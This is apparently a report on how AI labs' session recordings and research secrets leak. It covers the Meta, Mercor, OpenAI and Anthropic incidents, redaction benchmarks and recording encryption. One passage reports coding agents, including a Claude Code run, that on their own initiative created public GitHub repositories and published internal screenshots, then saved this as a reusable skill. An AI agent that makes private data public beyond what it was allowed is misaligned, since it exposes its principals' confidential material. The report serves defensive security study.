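Derived tables could also explain why the first fix didn't hold. Many data teams run scheduled jobs that delete a table every night and rebuild it from fresh data. If an engineer restricts the table by hand on Thursday afternoon, that night's job can replace it with one that has the old, open settings. Or the engineer may lock the first copy but miss the tables that other people have already made from it. A lasting fix has to cover the scheduled job and every later copy, and four hours is little time to find them all.

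Some software can pass restrictions on automatically. Apache Atlas, a catalogue that works with Hive, can record which tables were made from which and copy a label such as "sensitive" from a source to the tables made from it. Another program, Apache Ranger, can then block access to anything with that label. But if a researcher downloads the data and uploads it again as a new file, Atlas has no record of the connection.

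Sensitivity labels also don't protect records unless access controls enforce them. Ticong's list of the exposed material includes "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)". The reports don't define these ratings, but if they marked how sensitive each record was, Meta had identified its most sensitive records and still left them open. An employee could then have used the ratings to find those records first, as the attacker on GitHub used labels to find secret values.

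### What "no improper access" leaves out

A Meta spokesperson said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed". Meta, then called Facebook, gave a similar assurance in March 2019, after KrebsOnSecurity reported that the company's internal logs contained users' passwords in readable form.

Like most websites, Facebook stored each password in its login system as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the password. But a website has to receive the real password when someone logs in, and some of Facebook's internal applications wrote it to a log.

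Facebook had found the problem itself in January 2019, during a routine security review. It estimated that the logs had exposed the passwords of hundreds of millions of people who used Facebook Lite, a version for slow connections, and tens of millions of other Facebook users. It first put the number of Instagram users at tens of thousands, then raised it to millions a month later. KrebsOnSecurity's source at the company estimated the total at 200 million to 600 million people, with some passwords dating back to 2012, and more than 20,000 employees could search them.

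Facebook said it had found no evidence that any employee had abused the passwords. According to the source, though, about 2,000 engineers and developers had made around nine million queries for data that contained them. Most were presumably looking for something else, but an engineer who searches a log for an error can obtain passwords without doing anything improper.

The same problem affects any investigation of MCI. Bosworth told staff that Meta needed to "track down every data access and understand it". Access logs can show who queried a table and when, but not what the person noticed or remembered. There are also many people to check. Platformer reported in April that Meta planned to lay off 10% of its workforce, or about 8,000 people, which implies roughly 70,000 remained.

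Meta may find it even harder to tell employees whether the exposure affected them. It had said that it would separate MCI data from information identifying the employee, so it couldn't look up or delete one person's records. That would make it harder for a colleague to find all of one person's records, although private conversations often contain the names of the people in them. But if Meta can't look up an employee's records, it can't easily tell that employee which ones were exposed.

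In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the European Union, fined the company €91 million over the passwords. It found that Meta had failed to protect them properly, report the breach in time or document it as the law requires. The passwords had never been available to anyone outside the company, so the case shows that an internal exposure alone can lead to a large fine.

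### What carries over to an AI lab

Meta built MCI to supply training data, which probably made an exposure more likely. Researchers have to clean, reshape and combine data before training a model on it, and they make new copies at each step, whereas a security team can often leave a recording where it is until someone needs to watch it.

But security teams create derived data too. The recorders described earlier produce searchable text, screenshots and AI summaries, and a lab that wants software to spot suspicious behaviour will need example sessions to test it on. If an engineer saves 500 of those sessions to a general data warehouse, the copies are exposed in the same way as Meta's typing data, however well the lab protects the originals.

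A lab may also be tempted to use its security recordings for training. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended MCI by telling staff that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", according to WIRED. AI developers are trying to automate their own research, and records of skilled researchers at work are an obvious source of examples. If the employee's analysis of MCI's log files was correct, Meta had already built its training data collection on top of security software.

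Such an exposure could do more damage at a lab than it appears to have done at Meta. With one open table of session text, an employee on any project could search for another team's configurations and results, which would defeat the compartments that RAND recommends. Meta's data became readable without an outsider's help, but an outsider with a single stolen staff login could have read it too.

The simplest protection is to keep the recordings, and everything people make from them, in a separate warehouse. Researchers could analyse the data there but would need approval to save results anywhere else, and only the creator of a new table could access it until someone opened it to others. A later section covers who should be able to watch the original recordings. The lab should also test its restrictions from an ordinary employee's account, and repeat the test every day after a fix. At Meta,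 such a test on the morning of Friday, June 19 might have shown that Thursday's fix hadn't worked.

Collecting less data would reduce the risk further. In the July interview, Bosworth said that MCI had gathered too much of the same thing and that models learn more from variety than from volume. Meta had therefore taken on risk by storing a lot of sensitive material it didn't need. A security team can't cut back as easily, because it doesn't know in advance which hour of recording will show a theft.

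## How the Mercor breach exposed recordings held by a supplier to AI labs

Meta's recordings leaked within its own systems, so it could close the tables and check who had opened them. A lab has less control when another company records people who work on its models. In March 2026, attackers stole data from Mercor, which hires people to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other AI developers. Contractors have since alleged in court that Mercor took screenshots of their computers and that the attackers obtained those screenshots.

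### What a training data supplier knows

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to write and judge examples for AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Labs use these examples late in training, after a model has learned from vast amounts of text, to teach it to do particular tasks well.

Suppose a lab wants its model to give better advice on contracts. It sends the supplier a set of legal questions, two answers to each from its newest model, and instructions for the lawyers who will judge them. The instructions might include a rubric, or marking scheme, like this made-up one:

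| Feature of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds the clause that limits liability | +4 |
| Notes that the limit doesn't cover fraud | +3 |
| Cites a court case that doesn't exist | −10 |
| Runs to more than 300 words | −1 |

The lab can then train the model to produce higher-scoring answers. A competitor who obtains the rubric learns what the lab rewards and how heavily it penalizes invented cases, and can train its own model with the same scheme. The sample answers also show what an unreleased model gets right and wrong. Like the ablation table described earlier, a short document like this can hold the results of months of work.

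The breach may have exposed secrets including labelling rules, training strategies and the criteria for choosing data, according to The Next Web, which adds that one breach at a shared supplier can expose several rivals. Mercor's projects can use Slack for messages, Airtable for databases and Notion for documents, according to company help pages cited in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Some of the labs' instructions were therefore probably kept in ordinary office software, without the protection of a research server.

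### How the attackers got in

Mercor used LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to many AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software.

The malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM in one version, and every time Python started in the other, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The code searched the machine for access keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, describes Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had hit it.

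Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, says the intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30. The Next Web dates the malicious versions to March 27, but that date must be wrong if the intruder got in through them, because the access began three days earlier.

The attackers may have had a way into Mercor besides LiteLLM, but the size of the theft isn't evidence of one. An anonymous online analysis, *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, doubts that LiteLLM was the only way in because the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, which it argues was too short to steal the four terabytes the attackers claimed. Those 40 minutes limited only when people could download the malicious software. The stolen credentials would have worked until Mercor changed them or blocked the intruder. At one gigabit per second, four terabytes takes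 about nine hours to copy, and the intruder had up to six days.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Lapsus$, an extortion gang that security researchers believe works with TeamPCP, claimed the theft. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* mentions a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while most other reports give about four terabytes. The breakdown below combines the gang's claims with *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor on behalf of contractors.

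| Contents | Claimed size | Public evidence that the attackers took it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 TB | The gang published two videos |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 GB | Claim only |
| Candidate records, including Social Security numbers | 211 GB | Mercor confirmed the theft of some personal information |
| Internal messages and support tickets | Not stated | The gang published samples |
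| Screenshots of contractors' computers | Not stated | Lawsuits, and links in an unverified sample |
| Labs' project files | Not stated | Unverified samples |

Nolan (2026) writes in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that the two videos apparently show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. These samples suggest that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they can't show that it had all four terabytes.

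Mercor (2026) published its findings on June 25, saying that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected and that the impact on customers' information was also very limited. The first lawsuits put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. Since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million, the two descriptions could both be accurate.

The interview recordings make up most of the claimed theft but probably reveal the least about the labs. A recorded job interview captures a candidate's face, voice and work history, which a thief could use for fraud, but it is unlikely to contain a rubric. A lab searching the stolen data for its own secrets would have more reason to check the messages, project files and any screenshots.

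### Whether the thieves took pictures of contractors' work

Hausfeld's clients allege that Mercor used a monitoring program called Insightful to take screenshots on contractors' personal devices, and that the stolen data included those screenshots. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that by late April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, in which plaintiffs say the breach exposed data ranging from recorded interviews to screenshots. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with its clients.

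Mercor has called the lawsuits' claims speculative and says it complies with the law, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor's June statement doesn't mention screenshots.

The most specific evidence comes from the anonymously written *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*. It reports that two small files released by Lapsus$ contained the web addresses of stored screenshots, but its writers didn't have the images. If the files are genuine, Mercor kept screenshots of contractors' computers. The files don't show whether the thieves copied the images or only the list of addresses.

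The analysis also repeats a doubtful claim that the three terabytes of recordings and documents include every screenshot Mercor ever took. As a rough estimate, if 10,000 contractors each worked 20 hours a week and the software saved six 200-kilobyte screenshots an hour, the screenshots alone would fill three terabytes in about 12 weeks. The claim is exaggerated unless Mercor captured less than this or deleted older images.

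No published report describes a stolen screenshot showing a lab's instructions or an unreleased model's output. Such screenshots could easily exist, because a contractor judging two answers normally has the question, both answers and the instructions open on screen.

The analysis does report finding unreleased model outputs, but in text exported from Mercor's Airtable databases. According to the analysis, the samples included answers from unreleased Apple models. Nobody has publicly verified this.

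Screenshots also weaken Mercor's main reason for saying that customers lost little, which was that many customers run their projects on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. A lab that does this keeps its project files out of Mercor's databases. But if Mercor's software takes a screenshot while a contractor is using the lab's platform, Mercor receives a copy of whatever the platform displayed. The lab's server would record an ordinary login by an authorised contractor, but not the screenshot.

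### How the labs responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment in the first days, according to The Next Web. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, Teiss reports.

In June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. But Mercor's finances suggest that most of its big customers stayed. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in a Chinese report (Qiezi, 2026). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026), up from $10 billion before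 the breach.

The labs may have lost a lot even though they stayed with Mercor. Changing suppliers wouldn't recover a stolen rubric, and finding other experts would delay a lab's training. The labs also know more than the public, because Mercor gave each customer findings about its own data.

### What a lab can ask of a supplier

A supplier may record contractors' screens even if the lab never asked for it, because it pays many of them by the hour and wants to check that they are working. The lab should find out whether the supplier does this before a project starts. It can forbid screen capture on its projects, or accept a log of working hours without images.

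If the lab wants recordings as evidence in case of a leak, it can require the supplier to send them straight to storage that the lab controls. A supplier that has to keep them could encrypt them with keys held by the lab, as described two sections below. Either way, the lab should set a deletion date and ask that the supplier's own suppliers follow the same rules.

Using separate accounts and credentials for each customer would also limit what one intruder could reach. RAND recommends similar compartments inside a lab. Mercor said after the breach that it now regularly replaces its credentials and has tightened its cloud and network controls, but it did not say whether it separates customers in this way.

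### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

Attackers can also learn research methods from employees' conversations without breaching a supplier. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

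OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the hack in April 2023. According to the newspaper, they decided against a public announcement because the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI.

A forum can be easier for a thief to use than a recording of the same research, because a post may explain why a researcher changed a setting and include colleagues' objections, while someone watching a recording has to work out the reason. But the forum held only what people chose to write, so it would normally contain fewer credentials and less code than a complete session recording.

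### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in sales and administrative software made by other companies. Crónica Viva (2026), a Peruvian news site, summarises a Washington Post report that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

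A meeting transcript is a recording in text form, and it can hold as much research detail as a forum. An hour of conversation is roughly 9,000 words. If researchers discuss a failed training run, someone reading the transcript could learn what they tried and what they plan to do next without access to any research machine.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of internal information, but said it came only from IT, sales and human resources systems. It said source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), the information included some customers' contact and account details.

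Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked the access the same day, and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Cathedral gains publicity from a dramatic result and Anthropic has reason to play it down, but neither has said publicly that the transcripts contained research methods.

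### Whether a competitor gained anything

No public evidence shows that a competing lab used material from any of these intrusions, but that is weak reassurance because such use would be very hard to detect. Anthropic could count the exchanges in the distillation campaigns described earlier because the requests went through its own servers. A competitor that trains on a stolen rubric makes no such requests, and if its next model is better at contract law, the improvement might have happened without the rubric.

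The Mercor breach gave competitors the clearest opportunity to obtain leaked data, because Lapsus$ offered it for sale. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* reports that Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that the leak had made the training data of every major lab available to China. But the public record doesn't identify a buyer, and the contents that would matter most to a buyer are the least well verified.

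Mercor's ordinary business makes any gain from the breach harder to trace. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company wants more customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers. Kulikova writes in a Russian report that the founders of two rival data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, object to Mercor's sales of training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This dispute is unrelated to the breach, but if a Chinese model began to show signs of American labs' methods, investigators would have to consider purchased data as well as stolen files.

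The thief reportedly did take research information from OpenAI. A competitor who obtained it might have learned something useful, but there is no sign that any did. Cathedral's intrusion is even weaker evidence, because the company told Anthropic what it had found and the known contents were mostly about running a business.

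## How AI agents published internal screenshots, and why images are hard to redact

In 2026, coding agents at hundreds of organisations, including a leading AI lab, posted screenshots of internal software on GitHub while carrying out ordinary requests from developers. Anyone could download the screenshots without having to break in, unlike whoever stole Mercor's data.

### What Glow found

Glow's *PixelLeak*, a study from September 29, reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations and included images of customers' billing records and unreleased features. Some were screen recordings, including two from a financial services firm that demonstrated the system its staff use to move money.

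Glow doesn't name the AI lab or describe its images, so they may show only harmless interface changes, such as a new button. But the same accident could expose research. Suppose an engineer at a lab asks an agent to fix the colours on the dashboard where researchers follow training runs, and to show reviewers the result. The before-and-after screenshots would contain the runs' names and loss curves.

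Glow, which sells software that it says can stop agents from publishing internal images, hasn't explained how it found or counted the images. It also hasn't said whether outsiders downloaded any, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). The news site did its own check of gitshot, a small free tool that Glow linked to about a third of the affected organisations, and found about 130 public repositories that the tool had created (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). That fits Glow's count of over 100 accounts leaking through gitshot, but the total of 13,000 images comes only from Glow.

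### Why the agents used public repositories

When developers change a program, they usually open a pull request, a page where colleagues review the change before it takes effect. If the change affects what users see, reviewers want screenshots. A person can drag an image into the page in a web browser, but coding agents mostly work through `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. Until September 1, `gh` could add only text to a pull request, though developers had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020.

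Saving the pictures in the project's private repository didn't help, because GitHub's image server fetches pictures without logging in and can't open private files. Reviewers see a broken image instead. Pictures in a public repository display normally.

Glow reproduced the leak in its lab with Claude Code and Anthropic's Opus 5 model. It asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent created a public repository called `sweeper-demo/pr-assets` and put two screenshots in it. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository had to contain only the game's one file, and concluded that the "only way" to do both was to host the images elsewhere.

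That conclusion was wrong, because gh-image (2026), an add-on for `gh` available by June, can upload pictures from private projects and keep them private. The agent could also have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked where to put them. Glow's test was a single run, so it shows how the mistake can happen but not how often it does.

Gitshot's instructions warn that it creates a public repository by default and tell users not to upload credentials or internal dashboards. Developers can install the tool for more than 40 kinds of agent, but Glow says that at several large organisations the agent found it without help, so a developer may never have read the warning. If `gh` isn't logged in, gitshot sends the picture to a free file host called Catbox instead, where a search of GitHub would not find it.

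### How one workaround spread

At one software company, agents working for several engineers began publishing review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows for a certain kind of task. The skill applied to every development ticket, so the agents could repeat the workaround without first running into the problem. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

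As with the posts on OpenAI's forum, a competitor could learn more from the written explanations than from the images. A lab's agents could expose research in the same way if they wrote up each experiment for reviewers and attached the charts.

The company's security team had little chance of noticing the images, because in 93% of the cases Glow found, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, which a scan of the company's repositories would miss. Images attached to a release (a packaged version of a project) also don't appear in the repository's list of files. Glow therefore recommends checking everything public on the accounts of people who contribute to private projects, including those who have left the company.

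### GitHub's fix

GitHub (2026) added an `--attach` option to `gh` on September 1, eight days before Glow began contacting the affected organisations. The option uploads an image or video directly to a pull request, and GitHub's announcement mentions coding agents among the option's users. It doesn't yet work on Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October 23 fix to the check that determines which automated accounts may attach files, so some agents may have been unable to use the option at first.

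The new option doesn't delete screenshots that are already public or rewrite saved skills, so an agent that loads an old skill may keep publishing screenshots even though it no longer needs to. Heaton recommends searching agents' instruction files for the workaround and requiring a person to approve any action that makes something public. The company's GitHub settings can't enforce this approval on employees' personal accounts, where most of the images were, so the company has to enforce it through the agent's permissions or on the laptop where the agent runs. Glow points out that companies can configure most agents not to work unattended (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*).

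### Finding sensitive content in a picture

Blocking public uploads doesn't protect the recordings that a lab makes on purpose. The lab could try to redact these by masking the sensitive parts before anyone stores or watches the recording. Scanners that look for credentials in text can't read images, so an image redactor has to find the sensitive words and work out which pixels to cover.

In *ScreenLeak*, Beaumont (2026) tested both abilities in May. The text test used 422 short strings of the kind a screen recorder collects, such as window titles. The image test used made-up screenshots of apps including Slack, Outlook and a terminal, and 190 of the screenshots contained names, email addresses, keys or other sensitive details. A third test used 25 traces, which are records of an agent working through a task on a computer, each with four sensitive items on the screen. At the end of each trace,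 Beaumont asked the model for a short summary or next step and checked whether it repeated any of those items.

The figures show how often each tool missed or repeated nothing:

| Tool | Text strings | Screenshots | Agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 4.2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 3.2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% | 2.1% | 36% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% | 2.6% | Not tested |
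| Microsoft Presidio | 35.4% | 0.5% | Not tested |
| Small specialised detector | Not tested | 95.3% | Not tested |

Google Cloud DLP and Presidio are products for finding personal data, designed mainly for documents. The specialised detector only draws boxes around sensitive parts of a screen, and it has 28 million weights, far fewer than the general models. It typically took 0.285 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. At one image per second of recording, it would need about 17 minutes to process an hour of video.

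Beaumont has a commercial interest in the subject. He works on screenpipe, a program that records users' screens and makes them searchable, and he trained the winning detector. He writes that ScreenLeak is not a sales pitch and that "we don't sell a redactor product on the back of this". But screenpipe offers its text redactor free only for non-commercial use and invites companies to contact Beaumont about a licence.

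### How much a box has to overlap

The general models often returned the right sensitive text from screenshots and drew a box near it, but a box counted only if it matched the true one closely enough. Their low scores on screenshots therefore don't mean that they missed the text.

ScreenLeak measures the match by dividing the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch, and ScreenLeak requires at least 0.30. Suppose an access token occupies a strip of the screen 200 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. Here are three boxes that a tool might draw:

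| Box | Calculation | Score | Counts as a match? | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, but 100 pixels too far right | 2,000 ÷ 6,000 | 0.33 | Yes | Half the token |
| 4 pixels too large on every side | 4,000 ÷ 5,824 | 0.69 | Yes | The whole token |
| 800 by 40 pixels, around the whole token | 4,000 ÷ 32,000 | 0.13 | No | The whole token |

A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether any text leaked. A lab that didn't mind losing some of the surrounding picture could enlarge every box before masking. General models might then do much better than 4%, though ScreenLeak doesn't test this.

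The test also counts a whole screenshot as a failure if the tool misses one item. This is strict but reasonable, because a thief needs only one working key. If a tool finds each item 90% of the time, it will find all the items on only about 43% of screens that contain eight, assuming its misses are independent.

Video is harder to redact than a single screenshot. If the recorder saves one image a second, a token that stays on screen for ten seconds appears in ten images, and a single unmasked image reveals it. If misses were independent, a tool that caught the token in 95% of images would catch it in all ten only about 60% of the time. Neighbouring images look almost the same, though, so the tool would catch all ten or miss all ten more often than independence implies. A video redactor that detected the token in one image could also mask the same spot in the images before and after it. ScreenLeak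 used separate screenshots, so it doesn't measure how well that works.

### Made-up screens and real ones

Beaumont wrote a program that fills app templates with invented names, addresses and keys. He trained the detector on some of the program's screenshots and tested it on others made from the same templates and lists of names. The detector might have learned where the Slack template puts a person's name and only had to look there in the test images.

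A real researcher's screen has overlapping windows, half-scrolled notebooks and charts that no template includes. Beaumont calls the 95.3% an upper bound and expects a much smaller lead over general models on real screens. The three general models weren't trained on the templates, so their results don't have this problem, though their makers have since released newer models that may score higher. On its demonstration page, screenpipe warns that its image redactor works best on clean, standard apps and may miss things on unusual or low-quality screens.

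*WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) introduced a public benchmark for testing whether tools can redact screens, with 44,865 made-up images of shopping websites. Beaumont's benchmark came two months later, though Beaumont says no other public one exists. Neither collection looks much like a research session.

The closest match to a researcher's screen is in *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), which tested redaction on 480 artificial screens showing terminals, settings files, job logs and notebooks. Half of the screens were slightly blurred to imitate video compression. Negi and Beshane read the text with optical character recognition (OCR), then ran their own rule-based redactor on it. The redactor removed 889 of 968 keys and personal details (92%), compared with 58% for Presidio and 18% for the credential scanner Gitleaks. It did even better on three types of screen set aside until the test, although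 Negi and Beshane designed the screens, the rules and the scoring themselves.

Those 968 items were only the ones that OCR had read correctly. Negi and Beshane had planted 1,560, but left the other 592 out of the count because OCR garbled them so badly. A person watching the recording might read those easily. In the worst case, the redactor would leave 671 of the 1,560 items (43%) readable.

Small OCR errors also let secrets past the rules. Private keys normally begin with a line containing a row of hyphens. OCR turned the hyphens into long dashes, and the redactor missed 9 of 26 keys because its rule matched only hyphens. The redactor also removed text that a viewer would need. On the screens that were new to it, it removed about a quarter of the useful text. This included all 45 appearances of a server's address, which was removed because `deploy@10.0.4.12` looks like an email address.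 An investigator watching the redacted version couldn't tell which server the user had connected to.

Redaction systems have done worse in tests on real documents. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) used 500 pages of real invoices, letters and emails. The best system, GPT-5.5 with tools for cropping and enlarging the page, missed at least one name, contact detail or reference number on 96.8% of the pages that had any. But the test required an overlap of 0.75, which all three boxes in the table above would fail, and it counted a box with the wrong label as a miss even if the box hid the text, so the true share of unsafe pages is probably lower. Business documents also differ from screens, but the researchers didn't enter a redactor of their own.

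### Redacting what an agent writes

Agents often repeat what they read, which makes their transcripts difficult to redact, even though text should be easier to redact than a picture. *Soei* (2026) examines five months of one developer's work with coding agents and finds strings that look like credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. The developer wrote only 44 of the 1,326 records containing these strings, and the rest were the agents' messages and the commands they ran. Five tokens accounted for 208 of the clearest matches, an average of about 42 copies each.

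*Soei* also presents a system that filters each record before saving it, and the filtered version contained no matches. The result covers only one developer and the patterns the filter checks for, so a password in an unfamiliar form could remain.

*SlotGuard* (2026) describes a way to redact transcripts that keeps them usable. A program on the user's machine replaces each private value with a stand-in before the text goes to the company that runs the model. The stand-in stays the same throughout the session, so the agent can keep referring to the same file or key, and only the user's machine can restore the real value. A lab could store transcripts in this form, but it would also have to protect the table that links the stand-ins to the real values.

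Some session recorders also produce summaries, which can leak information too. In ScreenLeak's trace test, the models refused to repeat API keys but often revealed people's names, companies and internal repositories. Not every repetition is a mistake, because the user may want a summary that names a customer, and 25 traces are too few to rank the models. But a lab that wants to keep a project's name secret shouldn't expect a summarising model to leave it out unless someone tells it to.

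### Secrets with no recognisable form

All these redactors look for types of information that someone has listed in advance. ScreenLeak's categories include names, email addresses and keys, but not training methods. A perfect redactor of this kind would cover the engineer's name on the lab's dashboard but leave the loss curves visible.

Adding "loss curve" to the list wouldn't solve this. A detector could learn to recognise the shape, but a secret model's curve looks much like that of a public model in a tutorial. Numbers are harder still, because whether they are confidential depends on what they describe. The 80 in "80% complete" is harmless, but the 80 in "80 layers" may be confidential unless it describes a published model. To distinguish these cases, the redactor would need information about which projects are secret and what the lab has already published. Someone would also have to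 train or instruct it with examples of the secrets, which would create another copy to protect.

A general language model could make some of these judgements, since it can read the surrounding text. *TrajLong* (2026) uses one to check records of agents' work before training on them. The model flags tasks that involve confidential company projects, and the researchers discard the entire record of each flagged task instead of trying to remove the secret parts. That works for training data because other records can replace the discarded ones. A security team can't discard recordings of its most sensitive projects, because those are the most likely to show a thief.

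A lab could mask sensitive images in its session recordings and keep the originals. *CAPED* (2026), a system for agents that operate phones, covers private information in each screenshot, asks the user before revealing any of it and logs the decision. A similar tool for session recordings could show reviewers a masked version and reveal a chart only when an investigation needed it. The lab would still have to protect the unmasked originals.

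The cruder option is to exclude certain windows from recording. screenpipe (2026) tells users not to rely on its privacy filter alone for secrets that must not leak, and to exclude password managers. An investigator loses little if password managers are excluded. But if a lab also excluded its notebooks and training dashboards, it would have no recording of an insider copying from them.

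## How session recorders and Microsoft Recall encrypt what they capture

Redaction misses some secrets, and an investigator may need the unmasked original. A lab that records research therefore has to store some sessions with working credentials and training results still in them, and it usually protects those recordings with encryption.

Most makers of session recorders advertise encryption, but their products differ in where they store the keys and who can use them. Those differences determine whether a thief with a stolen cloud login can read the recordings.

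### A separate key for each recording

Recorders commonly use envelope encryption, which means encrypting each file with its own key and then encrypting that key with a master key kept in a separate service. In a toy version with four-digit numbers, encrypting means adding the key to the number digit by digit without carrying, so 8 + 9 gives 7. The recording contains only the code 4821, and the master key is 5150.

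| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder picks a random key for this recording | | 3907 |
| The recorder encrypts the code with that key | 4821 + 3907 | 7728 |
| The key service encrypts the recording's key with the master key | 3907 + 5150 | 8057 |
| The recorder stores both results and erases 3907 | | 7728 and 8057 |

To play the recording, the software sends 8057 to the key service. If the request comes from someone with permission, the service subtracts the master key and returns 3907. The software then subtracts 3907 from 7728 to recover the code, 4821. A thief who copies the storage gets 7728 and 8057, but can't turn them into 4821 without the master key, which never leaves the service.

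Anyone could break this toy by trying all 10,000 possible keys. Real recorders use the AES cipher, often with 256-bit keys, which have too many possible values to try. The key service is usually a key management service (KMS) run by a cloud company or a hardware security module, which is a device built to use keys without releasing them.

The extra layer makes a master key easier to replace. A lab with 100,000 recordings would have to re-encrypt only their 100,000 keys, about 3 megabytes in total, not the recordings themselves.

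Some systems add a key pair between each recording's key and the master key. Genesys' *Recording encryption key overview* describes how its call centre software encrypts each recording's key with the public key. Only the private key can decrypt it, and the customer's master key protects the private key. An AI lab's recorder could use the same design and hold only the public key. An attacker who broke into the recorder could then watch sessions in progress but couldn't open recordings that were already encrypted.

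A stolen private key would do much more damage than a stolen file key. A reviewer in *RFD 127* (eriktate, 2025), the public design discussion for Teleport's encrypted recordings, points out that a leaked file key exposes one recording, while a leaked private key exposes every recording from that year if the company replaces its key pair annually.

Losing a key can be as serious as leaking it. Genesys warns customers that it can't recover their recordings if they lose a master key, even one they have since replaced. An attacker who deleted the key could therefore make the recordings useless as evidence without altering them.

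### HashiCorp Boundary, from capture to export

HashiCorp's Boundary controls access to servers. HashiCorp's *Session recording* describes how a connection passes through a machine called a worker, which can record it. The worker saves the data sent in each direction rather than video of the screen, so a minute of simple terminal work takes up only about 20 kilobytes.

The recording grows if the user transfers files. Sending 50 megabytes produces a recording of about 50.1 megabytes. A researcher who copied the 200-megabyte adapter from the section on model checkpoints over a recorded connection would therefore leave a complete copy of it in the recording, which exposes far more than a video of the same terminal would.

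The worker first writes the recording to its own disk. When the session ends, it uploads the recording to the customer's bucket, a container for files in cloud storage, and then deletes the local copy. If the worker crashes or loses its connection to the bucket, the recording stays on the disk until the worker recovers. HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* warns that retiring a worker too early can lose a recording permanently. Even if investigators can no longer get the recording, someone who obtains the old disk might still be able to.

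The finished recording is a folder of files. According to HashiCorp's *BSR file data structure*, it includes:

- the names of the user, the server and the worker, with details of the login the session used
- the data that travelled in each direction
- a list of checksums, short values calculated from the contents of each file
- a digital signature of that list
- the recording's own keys, which the customer's KMS has encrypted

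Boundary stores a scrambled version of the server password it supplied for the session, so this part of the folder doesn't reveal it. But the user may type other passwords. Boundary keeps incoming and outgoing data in separate files and, according to HashiCorp's *Read a BSR file*, builds the terminal playback from the outgoing file alone. Like Meta's keystroke logs, the incoming file would probably contain passwords that the playback doesn't show, so someone with access to the bucket could learn more than someone who can only watch the playback.

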